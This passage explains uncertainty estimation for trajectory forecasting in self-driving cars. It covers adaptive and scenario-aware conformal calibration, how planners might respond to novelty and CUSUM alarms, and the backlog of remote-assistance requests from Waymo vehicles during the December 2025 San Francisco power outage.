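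The size of a prediction region does not show whether the uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic. Hossain, Teusch and Müller (2026) make this point about forecasting human body movements in *SPARC*, and add a separate epistemic score based on how unusual the input's features are. The 10% of examples with the highest scores had 1.79 times the average error. *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* (2026) describes how to use conformal prediction to set the alarm threshold for a novelty score. This limits false alarms in familiar conditions, but according to the paper, calibration alone does not guarantee out-of-distribution detection or physical safety.

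### Coverage and region sizes in traffic

One remedy for changing conditions is to adjust the region during the drive. Huang, He and Miao (2025), in *CUQDS*, estimate a spread for each forecast and multiply it by a factor $q$ to get the region's half-width. After each outcome they update the factor:

$$q_t=q_{t-1}+\eta\,(\bar E-\alpha)$$

where $\bar E$ is the share of regions that have missed so far and $\eta$ sets the size of the correction. If 20% have missed, the target is 10% and $\eta$ is 0.5, then $q$ rises by 0.05. Like CUSUM, this rule has to wait for outcomes.

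With a 90% target on the Argoverse dataset, coverage was 83% for HiVT and between 72% and 75% for three other forecasters. Without the adjustment, it was between 50% and 60%. Standard conformal prediction with a fixed factor reached only 40% coverage for one forecaster, LaneGCN. This is surprisingly low because the calibration and test recordings come from the same two cities, so something besides a change in traffic may be responsible. Huang, He and Miao do not report the size of the regions, so it is impossible to judge how much extra road the regions take up to achieve the better coverage.

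Shu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees*, calibrate each type of scene separately. They used eight-second forecasts on nuPlan, a large collection of driving recordings, and measured how often at least one predicted path stayed within its region of the true path throughout:

| Type of scene | Coverage, 80% target | Average area | Coverage, 90% target | Average area | Usable forecast |
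|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal driving | 91.1% | 29 m² | 96.9% | 96 m² | 3.9 s |
| Roundabout | 84.8% | 41 m² | 92.8% | 118 m² | 2.5 s |
| Lane change | 82.7% | 69 m² | 88.3% | 233 m² | 0.8 s |
| Intersection | 83.0% | 303 m² | 91.6% | 691 m² | 1.1 s |

(The "roundabout" scenes carry tags for pick-up and drop-off areas.) Coverage is close to or above the target, but the regions at intersections are too large to be practical. An area of 691 square metres is equivalent to a square 26 metres on each side, and a car that avoided all of it might never enter the intersection. The last column gives the point at which Shu and colleagues' risk formula, with the 80% regions, marks the rest of the forecast as unreliable.

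Separate calibration makes the regions reflect ordinary complexity much better. It does not detect novelty, since a new kind of scene still has to go into one of the four groups. A planner following the towed pickup might classify the scene as normal driving, because that group includes following another vehicle, and so use the smallest region.

### What a planner could do with each signal

When a familiar scene is ambiguous, the planner should choose an action that works for every likely outcome and delay the final decision. Suppose the self-driving car is 25 metres from the T-junction, travelling at 10 metres a second, and brakes comfortably at 3 metres per second squared. It needs 16.7 metres to stop, so it has 0.8 seconds before it must start braking. If it first slows to 7 metres a second, it has 2.2 seconds in total to see which way the other car turns. Two small regions, one for each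 turn, are more useful than one large region that covers both turns and the kerb between them.

For a novel road user, where waiting may not improve the forecast, the planner could allow for any physically plausible movement. If the towed pickup can accelerate at up to 4 metres per second squared in any direction, it may be up to 8 metres from its expected position after two seconds, whatever the forecaster predicts. This is more cautious than worst-case planning with ensembles, which considers only futures that at least one network predicts. It would stop a car in dense traffic, so the planner should reserve it for road users with high novelty scores.

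A CUSUM alarm indicates that recent forecasts have been unreliable in general, so the response should last longer. The vehicle could drive more slowly and leave larger gaps until the errors return to normal, or pull over if they do not. If a human driver is on board, it could hand over control, as Guo and colleagues propose.

Few studies have tested such responses. The two papers by Guo and Su leave the planner to future work, and Shu and colleagues suggest uses for their regions but don't test them. In *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors*, Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell (2026) did connect forecasts to a planner, for a simulated robot moving among recorded pedestrians in 268 scenarios. They trained forecasters so that predicted regions contained the true position as often as their stated probabilities implied, and report that the better-calibrated uncertainty improved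 the robot's planning.

Their planner must keep the probability of a collision with a pedestrian below a limit $p_{\text{col}}$. For a forecast with covariance $\Sigma$, the Mahalanobis distance $d$ between the robot and the pedestrian's predicted position has to satisfy

$$d^2\ge-2\ln\left(\sqrt{\det(2\pi\Sigma)}\;\frac{p_{\text{col}}}{A}\right)$$

where $A$ is the area in which the two would touch. This rule has an awkward property when uncertainty is very high. Take a limit of 5% and a combined radius of 0.6 metres. The required clearance is 0.8 metres if the forecast's standard deviation is 0.3 metres in each direction, and 1.6 metres if it is 1.2. Above 1.9 metres, the rule requires no clearance at all, because the pedestrian is then unlikely to be at any particular spot. A separate minimum distance and a penalty for passing close to the predicted position still apply. But simply widening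 the forecast whenever a novelty score is high could make this planner less careful. It would be safer to give the planner the novelty score as a separate input.

### When many vehicles ask for help at once

Driverless cars often rely on a remote operator as their fallback. Developers generally program them to stop and request help when unsure, according to self-driving safety expert Philip Koopman (quoted in Fortune, 2025). This works well if requests are rare and unrelated to each other, but they were not during a power outage in San Francisco on December 20, 2025.

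The outage affected nearly a third of the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but occasionally ask a person to confirm that a choice is safe. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Requests for confirmation spiked and created a backlog, and some of the resulting delays added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. Waymo paused its service in the area. Koopman described the episode as an "operational management failure" and did not think the cars' software was at fault.

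Remote operators can quickly be overwhelmed if cars ask for help more often. As a rough illustration with invented numbers, suppose 20 operators each handle two requests a minute for a fleet of 1,000 cars. If each moving car asks once an hour, about 17 requests arrive per minute and the operators can keep up. If each moving car asks every ten minutes, the queue grows until about 600 cars are standing still, each waiting 15 minutes. Requests triggered by novelty scores would be prone to the same problem, because an outage or a snowstorm makes the scene unfamiliar for every car in the city at once.

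Even with more operators, vehicles need a fallback that works without remote help, such as pulling over before they block a junction. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage also disrupted mobile networks, and a car without a connection cannot reach an operator. Some robotaxis also blocked each other, according to Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law, so a jam may be hard to clear if operators deal with each car separately.

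Waymo's main technical change was to give its cars information about regional outages so they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce requests in the next outage, but it depends on the company recognising the situation in advance.
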